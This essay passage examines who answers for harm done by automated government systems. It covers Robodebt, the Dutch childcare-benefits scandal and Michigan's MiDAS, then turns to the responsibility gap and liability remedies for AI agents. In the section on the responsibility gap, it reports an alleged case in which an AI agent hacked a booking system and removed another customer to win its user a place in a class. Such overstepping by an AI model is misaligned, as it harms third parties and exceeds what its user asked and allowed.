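Few of these people faced much punishment. The four who still worked in the public service received penalties such as fines, demotions and reprimands, according to the broadcaster SBS. The Nightly's *Kathryn Campbell among 12 public servants found to have breached the code* reports that two former department heads received none because they had left. One of them says she ordered the scheme to stop when ministers delayed, and lost her post two weeks later.

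In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that two of six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corruption. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that the commission didn't refer the two to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence. Anti-corruption bodies can force people to testify, but prosecutors can't use that testimony against them (Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*).

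Robodebt victims had their debts refunded or cancelled, and shared about $112 million in a first settlement. The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents, which supported a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. In June 2026 the court approved another $475 million. Most people can choose between a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 and an individual assessment of their losses. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to finish by March 2027 and the assessed ones to start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

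An AI agent that had read the legislation might well have noticed that it required the use of people's actual fortnightly income. But lawyers had already raised that problem, and officials had hidden or ignored their advice. The officials could also have ignored the agent's warnings or told it to stop giving them.

### The Dutch and Michigan scandals

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal lasted from about 2005 to 2019. The tax authority demanded back a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, from parents who had made a small mistake such as leaving out a signature or underpaying their own share of the fees. From 2013 it also used software that learned from past files to score applications for risk, and a foreign nationality could raise the score. Officials then checked the files with the highest scores by hand, without knowing why the software had picked them.

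A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that tens of thousands of parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". It blamed the tax authority, ministers, the parliament that had passed the strict law, and the judges who had upheld a strict reading of it until 2019. A lawyer at the tax authority had warned in a 2017 memo that the authority had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it.

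The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, though Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because the tax authority shares the state's immunity. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros, which only moved public money from one part of the state to another. Parents whom the government recognised as victims received at least 30,000 euros each, but many waited years.

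The Dutch software chose files for checking, while officials made the decisions and judges reviewed them. This human involvement did little to protect parents because the officials and judges were applying an unjust rule. An AI agent applying the same rule would have ruined the same parents, and probably faster.

Michigan's MiDAS system came closest to what an AI agent might do, because it made decisions and acted on them. From October 2013 it compared unemployment claimants' records with their employers' to find discrepancies, partly by spreading income over weeks in which people hadn't earned it. It then sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. Those who didn't reply within ten days could receive a finding of fraud and a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefit, which the state collected from wages and tax refunds.

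Fully automated findings continued until August 2015. When the state reviewed the findings, it reversed 85% of the roughly 40,000 that the software had made alone and 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which staff had taken some part. Human involvement may have reduced errors, although the two groups of cases may also have differed, and 44% is still a very high error rate.

The agency's director moved to another government job in 2017, and the state refunded about $21 million. Victims who wanted damages first had to establish that they could sue the state. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled four to three in 2022 that they could, and the state then settled for $20 million.

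In all three scandals, investigators could eventually identify the rule that caused the harm, such as "spread the income evenly". An AI agent might treat similar files differently and leave no such rule for them to find. Better software would have avoided some of the errors, but it wouldn't have made officials act on warnings they already had.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Blame is harder to assign when nobody could have foreseen the harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning may do things that neither could predict, so Matthias thought it unfair to blame them. The machine can't be held responsible either.

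Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon commits a war crime, its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong target, and the officer who sent it may not have been able to control that choice. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use weapons if nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they do.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a much smaller civilian case. An Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system, which he hadn't asked it to do, and removed another customer.

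Critics of the idea of a responsibility gap reply that someone always chose to use the machine. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) trace part of the confusion to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without step-by-step instructions, while philosophers following Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral principles. Medsker and Virmani argue that when an AI agent deletes a database, people designed its training, set its permissions and approved its use.

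American law is moving the same way. It generally holds the people and organisations behind an AI agent accountable, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026). Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). The law doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among those people.

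The critics are right about predictable errors. A minister who knowingly approves the agent described earlier, which wrongly suspends about 6,250 benefits a year, has accepted those mistakes, even though nobody can name the victims in advance. The critics' argument is weaker when an agent does something that careful testing gave no reason to expect. Punishing the minister for that would be unfair, but the state could still compensate the victim without finding anyone guilty, so the remaining responsibility gap is mostly about punishment.

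### Blaming the nearest person

A state can also hold the wrong person responsible. When an automated system does harm, the nearest human operator may take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

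After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, but Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's own software was driving.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how the design of human oversight affects overseers' sense of responsibility. The 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone running into problems, and had seven seconds each time to choose an action. The screen listed six actions. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system either left all six available or disabled some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last video, every action led to a crash.

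People with only one available action felt less responsible than the other groups, which didn't differ significantly from one another. These people didn't hold the developer more responsible, though. They had also made the best decisions in the first nine videos, so the safest design left its overseers feeling least responsible. Participants could reject all the actions, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

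A caseworker whose screen offers only an "approve" button is in much the same position. The study's participants weren't experts, and no real drone was at risk. The study measured how responsible people felt, not whom others would blame, so it doesn't directly test Elish's claim. But it suggests that an agency that gives its reviewers no real choice can't expect them to feel answerable for the result.

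### Tracing one wrongful suspension

Suppose an AI agent labels the woman's late wages as a bonus and proposes to stop her housing benefit. A caseworker approves the proposal in 29 seconds, and the woman loses her flat. The agent comes from an integrator, a company that builds agents on top of another company's model. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) also distinguishes agent providers from model providers.

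| Who | What they contributed | Why they may not answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Approved the agent and set a savings target | Never saw the case, and may have left office |
| Agency | Decided which steps the agent could take | May have immunity, or be liable only if an official was at fault |
| Caseworker | Approved the suspension | Had no time to find the error |
| Integrator | Wrote the agent's instructions on income | Has a contract with the agency, not with her |
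| Model developer | Trained the model that chose the label | Didn't know about this use |

The caseworker is the easiest person to blame, but is also the least able to explain the decision. Loi and Spielkamp give the example of a public employee who uses hiring software without adequate training. She can truthfully say why she relied on it, but her answer is unsatisfactory because she doesn't understand the software's limits, and the managers who pushed her to use it owe the applicant no explanation. Similarly, the caseworker could tell the woman only that the agent had proposed the suspension.

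The agency may be immune from lawsuits. People can generally sue a government only where the law allows it, and the main American statute that permits negligence claims against the federal government excludes claims based on discretionary policy choices. A decision to use an AI agent might well count as such a choice.

Even without immunity, the woman may need to find an official who did wrong. In the Robodebt case, Justice Beach thought it would have been "smooth sailing" to hold the government liable for its officials' acts. But the claimants would first have had to prove that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or recklessly ignored the possibility. If an agent mislabels a payslip and nobody notices, there may be no such official. The judge also mentioned a second route, which would suit AI agents better. The court would treat an act as the government's own if the government had authorised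 it or later accepted it.

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries because they were an expression of the company's own business activities. It rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026). By the same reasoning, an agency shouldn't escape liability on the grounds that its caseworker could have checked the payslip.

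Software contracts commonly protect suppliers by capping what the integrator owes the agency and what the developer owes the integrator, and the woman is a party to neither contract. American courts also tend to reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, such as a missed benefit payment. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so they wouldn't replace her benefit either. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act dates from before AI agents were in wide use.

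*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026, Just Security) finds that essential liability gaps remain, especially for model developers. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. These gaps matter more because the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch, however, argues that targeted changes to the law on compensation for harm would be enough, according to a summary of his article in The Regulatory Review, *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

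Missing logs can defeat a claim against any of the five. If no record shows what the agent read and did, the integrator can blame the developer's model, the developer can blame the integrator's instructions, and both can blame the agency's data. Records can also increase how much victims recover. The second Robodebt settlement, which relied on newly released documents, was more than four times the size of the first.

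### Which remedies would help

Most remedies start with a complaint, so they help the woman much more than they help a man whom a security service's agent has wrongly put under surveillance.

| Remedy | For the woman who lost her benefit | For the man who never learns of the surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| A named responsible official | Someone must explain the decision to her | Helps only if an inspector questions the official |
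| Strict liability for the state | She gets paid without proving fault | Nothing, unless someone tells him |
| A duty to keep records | She can show what went wrong | An inspector can find the error without a complaint |
| A fresh decision by a person | She may get her benefit back | Nothing, because he can't ask for one |
| Automatic repayment | She gets paid without applying | Nothing, unless the service can tell him |
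| Legal duties on the agent | It may refuse to stop the benefit unlawfully | It may refuse to watch him unlawfully |

A named official must have the power to stop the AI agent and enough staff to check it. Otherwise the agency has chosen in advance a "moral crumple zone", a person who will take the blame for harm they had little power to prevent. The rules should also let a government penalise officials for serious misconduct after they leave, which Australia couldn't do to most of the people it found at fault over Robodebt.

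Under strict liability, the state would pay for a wrongful decision even if no one had been careless. Axios describes a dispute over whether AI companies should be strictly liable or liable only when they fail to take reasonable precautions. The case for holding a government strictly liable is stronger, because a benefit claimant can't go to a competitor or inspect the system. Sill (2026) argues in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* that agencies should be accountable for their suppliers' AI as well as their own.

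Britain already has a comparable rule for self-driving vehicles. Once a vehicle is autonomous enough, liability moves from the person inside to the manufacturer or software developer, as the policy organisation interface explains. In the benefits office, liability would move from the caseworker to the agency, which could negotiate contracts that let it recover money from suppliers.

Taxpayers would pay if those contracts failed, and the officials responsible might lose nothing. Robodebt has cost the Australian government more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), but most of the compensation came long after the decisions that caused the harm. Strict liability works better for compensating victims than for disciplining officials.

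It also works poorly if victims have to apply. If the state owed 500 euros for each of the 6,250 wrongful suspensions, it would pay about 3.1 million euros a year. If only one victim in ten applied, it would pay about 310,000 euros, and the agent's mistakes would look cheaper than they were. Under Robodebt, the government unlawfully claimed money from 433,000 people, but only about 125,000 registered for the second settlement. An agency that discovers an error should search its files for everyone affected and pay them automatically. This is easiest for lost benefits, because the agency knows the amount, and hardest for losses such as an eviction.

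A new decision by a human official helps the woman only if the official has time to form an independent view and decides before her rent is due.

Srinivasan wants governments to require traceability before AI agents cause harm and courts have to improvise. Research ICT Africa's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* recommends trace codes for tracking related failures and a requirement that people be able to interrupt an agent. A duty to keep records also needs a consequence for breaching it. If the log is missing, a court could presume the claimant is right, so that the agency doesn't gain from poor record-keeping.

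Legal duties on the agent itself would resemble the law-following AI that O'Keefe and colleagues propose. They could prevent harm before anyone complains and would give courts a standard for judging the agent's actions. But the agent can't pay damages for breaking them, so the law would have to name a person or organisation to pay instead.

For the man under surveillance, an independent inspector matters more than a right to sue. The inspector would need the agent's complete logs, a random sample of cases to examine, and the power to end surveillance and order the deletion of data. If the man were later told about the surveillance, he could then claim compensation. German law generally requires the intelligence services to notify people whose communications they intercepted once notice no longer endangers the purpose of the surveillance, although an oversight body can agree to permanent secrecy.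 If the service never tells the man, the inspector can still stop the surveillance, but the man will get neither an explanation nor compensation.
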